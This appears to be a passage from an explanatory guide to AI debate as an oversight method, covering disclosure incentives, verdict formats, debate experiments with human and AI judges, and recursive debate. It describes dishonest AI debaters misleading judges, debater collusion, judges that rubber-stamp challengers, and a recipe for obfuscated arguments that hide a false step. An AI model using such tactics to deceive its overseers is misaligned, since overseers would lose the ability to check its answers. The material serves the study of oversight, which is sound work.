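Making one side's gain the other's loss is therefore not enough to bring out every fact, because some debater also has to benefit from revealing the missing one. Here the organiser could add a debater who argues for taking neither drug, or hold a separate debate comparing each drug with no treatment. Before any debate, it helps to ask which facts would weaken both sides' cases.

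The debaters' rewards can make this problem worse. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warn of an "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me" arrangement. It can arise if both debaters earn a reward when both answers seem good, or if both lose when the debate is inconclusive.

Rules that require agreement can also hide facts. Lipman describes a model by Onuchic and Ramos in which two members of a team each want outsiders to think well of their own work. If either can publish the team's results alone, the results come out. If both must agree, and outsiders can't see who refused, the results may come out only when they make both members look good. A debate rule that lets the two sides drop a point by agreement creates the same problem. Either debater should be able to present a fact to the judge without the other's consent.

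Adding challengers won't necessarily bring out more of the omitted facts. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing a fact takes effort or money, each party may disclose less because others might disclose it instead, and that under some conditions the judge is worse off with more parties. An organiser could make each challenger responsible for a different subject, such as harms or whom the figures apply to, so that none can leave the work to another.

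### When there isn't room for everything

Kovařík and Carey also worked out how many turns are enough in a simplified debate. The right answer depends on separate facts, which the debaters take turns revealing one at a time. The judge interprets each fact correctly but ignores that a debater chose it. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the judge reaches the right answer, because either debater could reveal everything alone. If each has one turn too few, the judge can be as wrong as possible.

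Suppose a treatment is safe only if ten conditions all hold, and they do. Each debater has nine turns. The honest debater proves nine of the conditions while the dishonest one talks about other things. If the judge initially gave each condition a 1% chance of holding, she still gives the treatment only a 1% chance of being safe, because the tenth condition is unproven. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side has to prove a lot while the other only has to avoid helping.

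A debater can also waste its opponent's turns. It might prove that someone in the drug trial died a week after starting treatment. Its opponent then has to use a turn to prove that the person died in a car crash. In some versions of the model, answering a single point like this takes several turns.

Running out of room matters less when the considerations are independent and the debaters start with the strongest. Each new fact then adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. Suppose the judge is at 50%, each side's latest argument moved the log-odds by no more than 0.1, and at most four relevant facts remain. Together, those facts can move the log-odds by at most 0.4, which would take her to about 60%. She can stop if that wouldn't change her decision.

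Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple test for debates that aren't tracking the truth: swap the order of the speakers. If the judge ends at 70% when one debater speaks last and at 30% when the other does, at least one of those verdicts is off by 20 percentage points or more, whatever the truth is.

### What to infer from a reply when time is short

If each side can say only a little, the judge can learn from what a debater chose not to say. In an example from *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), one debater claims that education has improved in most of the world's capitals, and the other proves that it has got worse in Bangkok. The first debater can prove that it has improved in Manila, Cairo, Mexico City and Brussels, but has time to mention only one.

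Half of 38 students at Tel Aviv University chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When Glazer and Rubinstein replaced Bangkok with Amsterdam for another 62 students, 78% chose Brussels.

Glazer and Rubinstein argue that it can be reasonable to find Manila a more persuasive reply to Bangkok than Cairo, even though Manila is no better evidence about the world's capitals. If a debater answers Bangkok with Cairo, listeners take it as an admission that Manila would have counted against her. Similarly, if the challenger raises bleeding and the proposer replies that the drug is cheap, the patient has some reason to suspect that the proposer has no good answer about bleeding.

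One analysis covers a debate about five equally important facts, each of which favours one side. The judge wants to side with whichever debater has at least three facts in their favour. The debaters can't lie, and between them they can reveal only two facts. There are 32 possible combinations of facts. Under the best possible rules for each kind of debate, the judge is wrong in four combinations if one debater reveals both facts, five if both debaters speak at once, and three if one speaks and the other replies. The best rules for replies count some facts as good answers to a given argument and others as bad ones, even though all the facts carry equal weight.

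These rules amount to an arbitrary list of which fact answers which, so no judge would think of them unaided. A simpler rule is that a debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region. This rule gives the wrong verdict in seven of the 32 cases, which is worse than hearing only one debater under good rules. A judge should therefore treat an evasive reply as a hint rather than proof.

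Another of their rules always gives the correct result. One debater lists three facts that it says are in its favour, and the other wins only by proving that one of them isn't. If at least three of the five facts favour the first debater, it can give a list that nobody can refute. If fewer do, any list of three contains a false entry, and the opponent only has to prove that entry false. The same rule solves the problem of the ten safety conditions. The proposer asserts that all ten hold, and the challenger has to name one that doesn't.

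The same approach helps against omissions because a proposer who wants to hide a fact may have to lie about it instead of leaving it out. The organiser could require the proposer to state how many people out of 1,000 the drug helps, how many it seriously harms, and whether those figures apply to this patient. If the proposer says that the drug seriously harms nobody, the challenger can refute it with one quotation. This works only if the organiser knows which kinds of facts to ask about and the challenger knows the true figures.

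Lipman describes a related method, from a 1990 paper by Fishman and Hagerty, for a seller who has time to show only one feature of a product. If the seller has to show the first good feature on a fixed list, a buyer who is shown the fourth can tell that the first three are bad.

### Why a yes-or-no verdict is a poor fit

When the judge can only answer yes or no, the challenger often has no reason to add a qualification. Suppose a drug halves the risk of stroke but also causes bleeding. If the question is whether the drug halves the risk of stroke, the answer is yes, and the bleeding is irrelevant. A judge who rejects that answer because it is misleading marks a true statement as false.

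Asking whether the patient should take the drug is better, but it has a similar weakness. Suppose the drug caused a bleed in 3 in 10,000 people instead of 3 in 1,000. Taking it might still be sensible, in which case the challenger would lose whether or not it mentioned the bleeding. It would then have no reason to mention the risk, and the patient might never learn of it, even though she would have wanted to know.

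Yes-or-no verdicts also weaken the pressure to disclose when there is no challenger. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one version, the seller profits only from selling the product with an add-on, which the buyer wants only if she expects the quality to be at least 0.75. The seller can prove any true fact about the quality, but when it is at least 0.5, the seller proves only that. The average quality above 0.5 is 0.75, so the buyer accepts. Half of all products sell, including those between 0.5 and 0.75, which she would have refused if she knew their exact quality. Sellers of the best products have no reason to prove more, because they already make the sale.

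If the buyer could instead buy a little more for each small increase in quality, sellers of better products would gain by proving their quality, and unravelling would start again. She could also refuse to buy without proof that the quality is at least 0.75, but she would need to know to demand that proof.

There are two alternatives to a yes-or-no verdict. The judge can give a degree, or she can choose the better of two answers. In the drug example, they work as follows:

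| Verdict | Question for the judge | Effect of the bleeding figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does the drug halve the risk of stroke? | None, because the answer is still yes |
| Degree | How many more or fewer people in 1,000 have a stroke or serious bleed? | The estimate changes from one fewer to two more |
| Better answer | Which answer helps this patient decide? | The challenger's corrected answer should win |

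If the judge gives a verdict on a scale instead of a yes or no, even a small correction can affect the reward. In Kovařík and Carey's version, each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1. A debater's reward is the distance between the judge's final belief and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between that belief and the debater's own answer. If the proposer says 0.9, the challenger says 0.4 and the judge's final belief is 0.5, the challenger gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the proposer gets −0.3. The scale has to be clear, though. Counting strokes and bleeds together treats them as equally bad, which the patient may dispute, and a score out of ten for "how good the drug is" would be hard to interpret.

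A patient who chooses the better of two answers doesn't need a scale. The challenger can write, "The drug lowers your risk of stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, but causes a serious bleed in 3 in 1,000." The patient can prefer this answer without calling the original false, and it only has to be modestly better to win.

For oversimplified answers, this is usually the best of the three. It still fails if both answers leave out the same thing. A judge may also prefer an answer simply because it is longer and looks more thorough. Giving both answers the same length limit would help with this, since a challenger who adds an irrelevant caveat would have to drop something useful.

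### When the verdict is right but the judge still gets a slanted picture

Holland and colleagues consider a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who says it is unsafe is right and can prove it in many ways, but consistently chooses evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but may also blame whoever maintained it, even though nobody debated who was at fault. The opponent is arguing that the bridge is safe, so it gains nothing by offering another explanation for the damage.

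In one model of cross-examination, a debater always shades its probabilities, within the margin of error, in a direction that depends on a fact outside the debate. The information the judge receives about that fact grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shading, until she could work out the fact completely. A debater who shades half as much can therefore convey a similar amount in four times as many rounds. This measures how much the transcript reveals about the fact, not whether the judge ends up believing something false about it.

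Holland and colleagues also propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, while a consistent lean doesn't, so the smallest lean the judge can detect shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. With a window of 100 rounds, the judge can detect a lean a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable in a single round.

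With this check, a debater defending a right answer without skewing its numbers wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose lean is above the detection threshold wins less than 1%. The guarantee covers only a constant lean of the kind in the model. Holland and colleagues didn't test the check on language models.

A debate in words has no numbers to average. If readers are likely to infer who is to blame for the bridge damage, the organiser can hold a second debate on what caused the damage, in which one side gains by presenting the other explanations.

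## How to tell whether the challenger knows more than the judge and can show it

A challenger can add a missing fact only if it knows it, and that does little good unless it can convince the judge. Some experiments on debate have found large gains in accuracy and others have found none. Much of the difference depends on whether the challenger knew something the judge didn't and could show it to her. An organiser can measure both before relying on a debate, using about a hundred answers that someone has already checked.

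### Debates about a story

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired experienced writers to argue for each answer in at most 500 characters, with up to three extracts from the story as support. Then 194 other people judged which answer was right. They had 90 seconds and could also look through the whole story in that time. For some questions they saw the arguments and the extracts, for others only the extracts, and for the rest neither. They did best with the extracts alone and worst with neither, so adding the arguments to the extracts didn't help.

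The writers in that experiment worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the false argument. The team added replies in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges, chosen for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each verdict and could decline to answer. With only the story and the extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1% of the time. They were right 72.8% of the time with the arguments and 72.2% after also reading the replies. The fall was not statistically significant. When the team raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges were wrong 13.7% of the time without arguments and 13.3% with them.

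In the New York experiment, Michael and colleagues took questions from the same collection but let the judge see only the passages that debaters quoted. Debate helped the judge when people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear gain with AI debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, writing at the same time, with 150 words each per round. For each turn, the software generated 16 versions of the argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade. The consultant's arguments were selected the same way, and it had twice as many words. The judges, either people or AI models, again saw only quotations from the story.

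| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Access to the story | Right with debate | Right with consultancy | Right with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with replies | People | People | Whole story, for a limited time | 72% | Not tested | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Quotations only | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Quotations only | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
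| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | Quotations only | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | Quotations only | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The experiments used different questions and judges, so the figures can be compared only within a row. An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate gave the AI judges in the last row about three-fifths of the accuracy they would have gained by reading it.

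Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different strengths. Debaters that won more often overall had a larger advantage when defending the right answer, so judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Judges were less accurate with more persuasive consultants, because a consultant defending the wrong answer has nobody to contradict it.

The human judges' confidence was also a useful guide to which verdicts were right. Judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. An organiser could have accepted those verdicts and sent the other questions to someone who had time to read the story.

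### What a checked quotation adds

As in the New York debates, Khan and colleagues used software to check each quotation against the story. They told the judge to trust only the verified ones.

Without this check, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a scene that supports it, and a judge who can't read the story would have to choose between two complete but incompatible accounts. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates where debaters can offer this kind of evidence. They suggest that simulators could play the same role in mathematics, and experimental data in physics. Anyone setting up a debate should ask what the equivalent is in their field and whether the judge has reason to trust it.

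A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the story. The judge needs an opponent to point out when they don't mean what the debater claims, or when the next sentence reverses them. Human consultants in New York, who argued unopposed, quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two human debaters did together, yet their judges were right less often. The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so judges relied heavily on the two sides to find the passages that mattered.

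That reliance also helps explain why debate didn't help judges who could see the text. Debaters in these experiments help partly by finding the right passage, and a judge who has the story can find some of those passages herself. Michael and colleagues suspect that Parrish's judges learned so much by skimming that they paid little attention to the arguments. The New York debates also ran longer and let judges ask questions, which may also explain the difference in results. Questions are the less likely cause, because Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask them.

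Kenton and colleagues extended debate from reading comprehension to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with stronger AI models debating and weaker ones judging. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's side at random. But it gave little or no advantage over a judge working alone on the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

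If the challenger's only advantage over the judge is access to a document, the organiser should consider giving the judge the document. A debate is more useful when the document is too long for the judge to read, or when the challenger can reason about it better than she can.

### Why the honest side lost

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human debate in which the judge chose the wrong answer and recorded the causes, often more than one per debate. There were only about 24 such debates, so the share for each cause is a rough estimate.

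The most common cause was the missed evidence mentioned earlier. In 38% of these debates, though, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge overlooked it. In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge held, and in 21%, the debaters hardly answered each other. In 8%, the honest debater said something false and the dishonest debater exposed it. At least one honest debater lied, thinking it would help.

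In consultancy, the main problem was instead that judges failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of the mistaken verdicts. An opposing debater would have had a strong incentive to quote that evidence.

The GPT-4 debates failed to beat consultancy for two reasons. First, GPT-4 was a poor challenger. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it much worse at answering its opponent. Second, it was a poor liar, which left a challenger little to correct. As a consultant defending the wrong answer, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. When Khan and colleagues read the debates that their human judges got wrong, they too found that the usual cause was a weak argument for the right answer, typically one with badly chosen quotations.

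### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied what distinguishes helpful debates from unhelpful ones when the judge can see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. In each of five pairings, a stronger model acted as both proposer and challenger, and a weaker model judged.

They compared judges by a score called macro-F1, because accuracy can make a judge that accepts nearly everything look better than it is. Let E be the total number of wrong verdicts, A the number of right answers the judge accepted and R the number of wrong answers it rejected. The score for right answers is 2A / (2A + E), and the score for wrong answers is 2R / (2R + E). Macro-F1 is the average of the two, and a perfect judge scores 1. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60%, but it scores 120 / 160 = 0.75 for right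 answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

The table gives the gain from debate over a consultancy in which the same proposer defended the same answer unopposed. It also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program or working out the puzzle's rule. (The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names give the models' sizes in billions of parameters.)

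| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
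| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row depends partly on the judge's instructions. This judge was originally told to be sceptical of the proposer, which seems to have made it reject good programs when there was no challenger. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved, debate barely changed and the gain fell to 7.3 points. The effect of debate on the three successful pairings was therefore between 7 and 16 points. For the other two, the samples were large enough that a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points is unlikely.

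Debate helped mainly by reducing wrong acceptances, as the puzzle results for Opus show. When the judge saw only the answer, it wrongly rejected right answers on 21.0% of all puzzles and accepted wrong ones on 16.0%. When it also heard the proposer defend the answer, wrong rejections fell to 2.5%, but wrong acceptances rose to 27.7%. An explanation makes both right and wrong answers easier to believe. Adding a challenger reduced wrong acceptances to 18.5% and wrong rejections to 0.8%.

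Adding a second consultant isn't enough to produce this effect. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants on the programming problems, results with the first Qwen pairing did not improve significantly over one consultant, and results with the second got worse.

### What the successful pairings had in common

Elasky and colleagues propose a condition with two parts. The challenger must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the objection instead of repeating it.

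On the first Qwen pairing, the judge scored 0.66 from the answer alone and 0.83 after the debate. The challenger's own decisions to agree or disagree work out to a score of about 0.86. On the two unsuccessful pairings, the challenger was no better than the judge, or only negligibly better, so it had no extra knowledge to give the judge.

Other measures of ability don't predict who benefits from debate. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in pairings where debate didn't help. The judge's skill at solving the problems didn't predict the benefit either, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't.

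The second part of the condition concerns what the judge does with an objection. On one programming problem, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct output was 1. The challenger named that input and the correct output, though it misstated what the program printed. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain. It dismissed the objection and reported 99% confidence. Running the program once, or reading its three lines carefully, would have shown that its output for 0 was wrong.

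A judge can write out a long verification without testing anything in dispute, so an organiser should be careful about what counts as checking. On 35% to 70% of the wrongly accepted programs, depending on the pairing, the judge had run only test cases that the proposer or challenger had already presented. A judge can also check too eagerly. In one debate, both sides correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them by describing a bug that the line of code above it made impossible.

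The checking rates come from a Claude Opus model that labelled 51 to 89 verdicts for each figure, and no human confirmed its labels. The rates are good enough to establish a fall from 82% to 31%, but not to distinguish 88% from 91%.

The larger weakness is that there were only five pairings. Both parts of the condition held in three and both failed in the other two, so the results don't show whether a judge who checks would benefit from a mediocre challenger, or whether a very good challenger could help a judge who doesn't check. The three successful pairings were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis, which is fair. It's still sensible to test, since a challenger that knows no more than the judge can improve her verdicts only by making her look again.

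### Whether the judge checks or copies

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three pairings on mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026) and became more doubtful about the judges. In successful pairings, the judge usually ended up about as accurate as the challenger, as it would if it simply adopted the challenger's opinion. They now think the judge is probably "just rubber stamping", despite instructions to verify.

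For the first Qwen pairing, the judge's reported recall (roughly, the share of answers it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the challenger was right and 0.47 when the challenger was wrong. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.90 and 0.56. A judge that always copied the challenger would score 1 and 0, but these judges resisted a mistaken challenger about half the time, so "rubber stamping" seems too strong. Some of the drop is also due to question difficulty, because a challenger tends to be wrong on hard questions.

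A judge who copies the challenger does no harm when the challenger is honest and better informed, but then the organiser could skip the judge and use the challenger's opinion. The judge is useful when the challenger is mistaken or has a reason to mislead. In these experiments challengers could agree with the answer, and most of their errors were flaws they had missed. They wrongly objected to right answers on only 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programs. A commenter on the June post objected that such a challenger is an aid to the judge, and that the experiment is weak evidence about debates between opponents. That's a reasonable limit on the result, because a judge who relies on a cooperative challenger might do much worse with one that attacks every answer.

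The same commenter suspected that macro-F1 was biased towards debate, because a judge can score higher on it by giving both verdicts about equally often. This can happen. If 60 answers are right and 40 are wrong, a judge that accepts half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of about 0.49, while one that accepts 90% at random gets 0.44. Elasky and colleagues replied that on the first Qwen pairing this effect accounted for about one of the 14 points. They also reported ordinary accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three original successes and by about one point on the two failures, so the main result doesn't depend on the choice of score.

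The choice of baseline matters more. On mathematics, debate raised the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 from 0.682 in consultancy to 0.746. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposer's answer, with no defence and no challenger. The consultant's advocacy had misled the judge, and the challenger only corrected for that. With the weakest Qwen pairing, the judge scored 0.625 with the answer alone and 0.575 with the full debate. Only the strongest of the three mathematics pairings did better with debate (0.690) than with the answer alone (0.641).

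The challenger's advantage also depends on how good the judge is. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge on the programming problems with the 122B model, the gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The gain shrank because the larger judge scored 0.805 in consultancy, close to the 0.837 it scored with a debate, and not because debate got worse. Someone who can use a better judge may not need a challenger.

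### How many turns are worth paying for

On the successful pairings, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's score. After reading only the answer and one objection, the judge gave the same verdict as it did after a full debate on 94% to 99% of the questions. On the weakest Qwen pairing, the rebuttals changed 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, but the judge's score didn't improve.

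A single objection cost about $0.13 per puzzle with Gemini, compared with $0.49 for the full debate. One good objection is therefore a sensible default when the judge can see the whole problem and the challenger has read the answer before speaking.

This may seem to conflict with the New York debates, where judges often went wrong by stopping after one round. In those debates, however, the opening statements were written blind and the judge had no other source of evidence, so the second round was her first chance to see either side answered and brought new quotations. In Elasky's experiments the first objection was already an answer to the proposer, and the judge could look up everything else. (Extra rounds might also matter more when developers train debaters to win.)

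### A trial run

Whether a challenger helps depends on the models, the task and the judge's instructions, so results from someone else's experiment are a poor guide to one's own. The gpt-oss models gained nothing from debate over consultancy on programming and 6.4 points on mathematics. In November 2026, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, found little or no benefit from debate over a lone judge in spotting sabotaged research. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the challenger's advantage on a small set of checked answers first. One way to do this is as follows:

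1. Collect 100 answers that the proposer has given to the kind of question it will face in use, and have someone reliable establish which are right.
2. Show the judge each answer without any argument and record the verdict.
3. Ask the challenger whether it agrees with each answer, and record that too.
4. Show the judge each answer with the challenger's response and record the new verdict. An AI judge can start afresh. Human judges remember, so different people should see each answer in the two conditions.

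If the proposer normally defends its answers at length, the organiser should also test the judge with that defence and no challenger. Otherwise she can't tell whether the challenger adds something or only undoes the defence's effect on the judge.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 answers are right and 40 are wrong, and the trial gives these invented results:

| | Judge alone | Challenger's own opinion | Judge with challenger |
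|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 60 | 55 | 56 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 40 | 24 | 10 | 12 |
| Total errors | 29 | 14 | 18 |
| Score for right answers | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Score for wrong answers | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The judge alone accepts 55 right answers, rejects 16 wrong ones and makes 29 errors. Her scores are 110 / 139 = 0.79 for right answers and 32 / 61 = 0.52 for wrong ones, which average 0.66. With the challenger, she accepts 54 right answers, rejects 28 wrong ones and makes 18 errors. Her scores are then 108 / 126 = 0.86 and 56 / 74 = 0.76, which average 0.81. Accuracy rises from 71% to 82%.

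The challenger's 0.85 in the middle column is well above the judge's 0.66, so the challenger could help the judge. If the two scores had been equal, the organiser would have had little reason to keep that challenger as it was. She could have tried a stronger one, or given the same one something the judge lacks, such as the source documents or a way to run programs.

If the challenger had scored 0.85 and the judge had stayed at 0.66, the problem would be how the judge handles objections. It might help to have her name the most telling check before ruling, as suggested earlier. If the judge is an AI, it may be easier to change the model.

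To find out how the judge improved here, the organiser should look at the 14 answers on which the challenger was wrong. If the judge followed the challenger on 12 of them, she is getting most of her accuracy from the challenger and providing almost no protection against its mistakes. The organiser could also have the challenger attack 20 answers known to be right. A judge who rejects most of those answers isn't ready for a challenger with any incentive to win.

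Counting how many verdicts changed in each direction also helps. A drop from 24 wrong acceptances to 12 might mean that the judge corrected 14 verdicts and changed two from right to wrong. If the challenger made no difference and each change was equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 14 to 2 would happen less than once in 200 trials. The increase in wrong rejections from five to six could easily be chance.

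A trial of 100 answers can detect only a large effect. Elasky and colleagues needed nearly a thousand problems to rule out gains above 3 to 5 points, and scaling their figures down suggests that 100 answers would reliably detect gains of about 10 to 15 points. That may be enough for an organiser, because a smaller gain might not justify using a challenger.

Mistakes in the answer key do more damage than a small sample. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. On one set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. They later traced this to faulty tests and the ambiguous instructions described earlier, which had caused correct programs to be marked wrong. With a key like that, an organiser would have rejected a challenger for being right. It's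 worth having someone reread every case where the judge and the challenger agree with each other but not with the key.

The organiser should repeat the trial whenever the proposer changes, because a stronger one may make mistakes that neither the judge nor the old challenger can find. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Elasky and colleagues, measured how often a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one in four games, including debate. For a given difference in strength, measured in Elo points as in chess, supervision succeeded most often in debate. In all four games, it succeeded less often as the supervised AI became stronger.

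A challenger can still be most useful when it is much better than the judge. A weak judge makes more errors alone, so a challenger has more to correct, but the verdicts may still be worse than those of a strong judge without help. In a trial, the organiser should therefore look at how many wrong answers the judge still accepts, as well as the gain. In the invented example that number is 12 out of 40, and whether it is low enough depends on what happens when someone acts on a wrong answer.

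## How to narrow a long argument to one point the judge can check

One objection was usually enough in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, because the judge could look up everything else herself. She can't do that when an answer depends on a hundred scientific papers or thousands of lines of code. The debaters then have to narrow their argument to a single point that settles the dispute and is small enough for her to check.

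### Splitting a claim until the judge can decide it

Debaters usually narrow an argument recursively. The proposer supports its claim with several sub-claims that together imply it, and the challenger picks one to dispute. The proposer then splits that sub-claim in the same way, and they repeat this until they reach a sub-claim the judge can decide directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes such a debate about a large change to a program. The challenger says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function on that input, and the challenger disputes a single line of the trace, where the function calls a library (code that somebody else wrote). The proposer quotes the library's documentation. The challenger replies that the live system runs a different version of the library.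 The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the program.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how quickly this narrows a dispute. Suppose the proposer says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. It has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and it says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The challenger disputes the 11. The proposer splits that into 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and the challenger disputes the 5. At each split, the proposer can choose which half to put the extra prime in, but it has to include it in one of them. After seven choices by the challenger, the proposer might be left claiming that 99 is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of numbers adds up and that 99 is 9 × 11. If the limit were a trillion instead of 100, about 40 rounds would be enough.

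### What debate could settle if the debaters had no limits

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe how much debate can expand the range of problems a judge can settle. Suppose the amount of work the judge can do doesn't grow explosively as questions get longer. By checking an answer from one AI, she can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find, like a completed sudoku. With a debate, she can settle problems in PSPACE, the class mentioned earlier, which contains everything in NP and, most researchers believe, a great deal more, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

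Debate lets the judge decide more questions than she could with a single AI because the two AIs reply to each other. A single AI needs only an argument the judge would accept, while an AI in a debate needs one she would accept whatever the other side says next. Each further turn adds another reply to account for, but the judge still follows only one line of argument, as in the holiday example.

The judge may not have to read much of the argument. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a judge can settle a dispute about a computation with s steps by reading log₂ s + 3 bits. For a computation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits. Twenty identify the step the challenger disputes, and the other three are the proposer's result for that step and its two inputs.

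These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, the challenger had to know the right count for every range to tell which half contained the lie. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and don't expect real AI systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that assuming unlimited debaters had caused serious trouble in their trials with people. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

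The standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest proposer says that the number is prime. To support this, it splits all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor.

The challenger knows that at least one of those ten sub-claims is false, but it doesn't know which. If it could pick the right range every round, it would end up at a factor, which neither debater can find. So it has to guess, and if it picks a range without a factor, the proposer's sub-claim about that range is true and the proposer wins.

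The original hope was that a liar would run out of replies because each lie has to fit the facts around it. Here the proposer doesn't know where the lie is either, so it doesn't need to invent anything to cover it.

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the proposer picks a statement A that both debaters consider about 50% likely. It makes two sub-claims, that A is true and that F is true if A is true. Exactly one of them is false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, because F is false. The proposer can split each sub-claim in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 final claims, of which one is false, and a challenger who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

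In ordinary language, the proposer picks supporting claims that sound like something an honest expert would say. Each claim is probably true if the proposer's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying.

### Why the judge can't tell which case she is in

The judge can't safely reject every argument that the challenger says has a hidden flaw, because an honest proposer may also need a long argument in which every step matters. A dishonest challenger can then say that the argument contains a mistake it can't locate, which is exactly what an honest challenger says about an obfuscated argument.

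Checking a few random steps of a long argument hardly helps the judge. If one of 1,000 steps is false, ten random checks will miss it 99% of the time. Finding no error is therefore almost no evidence that every step is true.

Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a final claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

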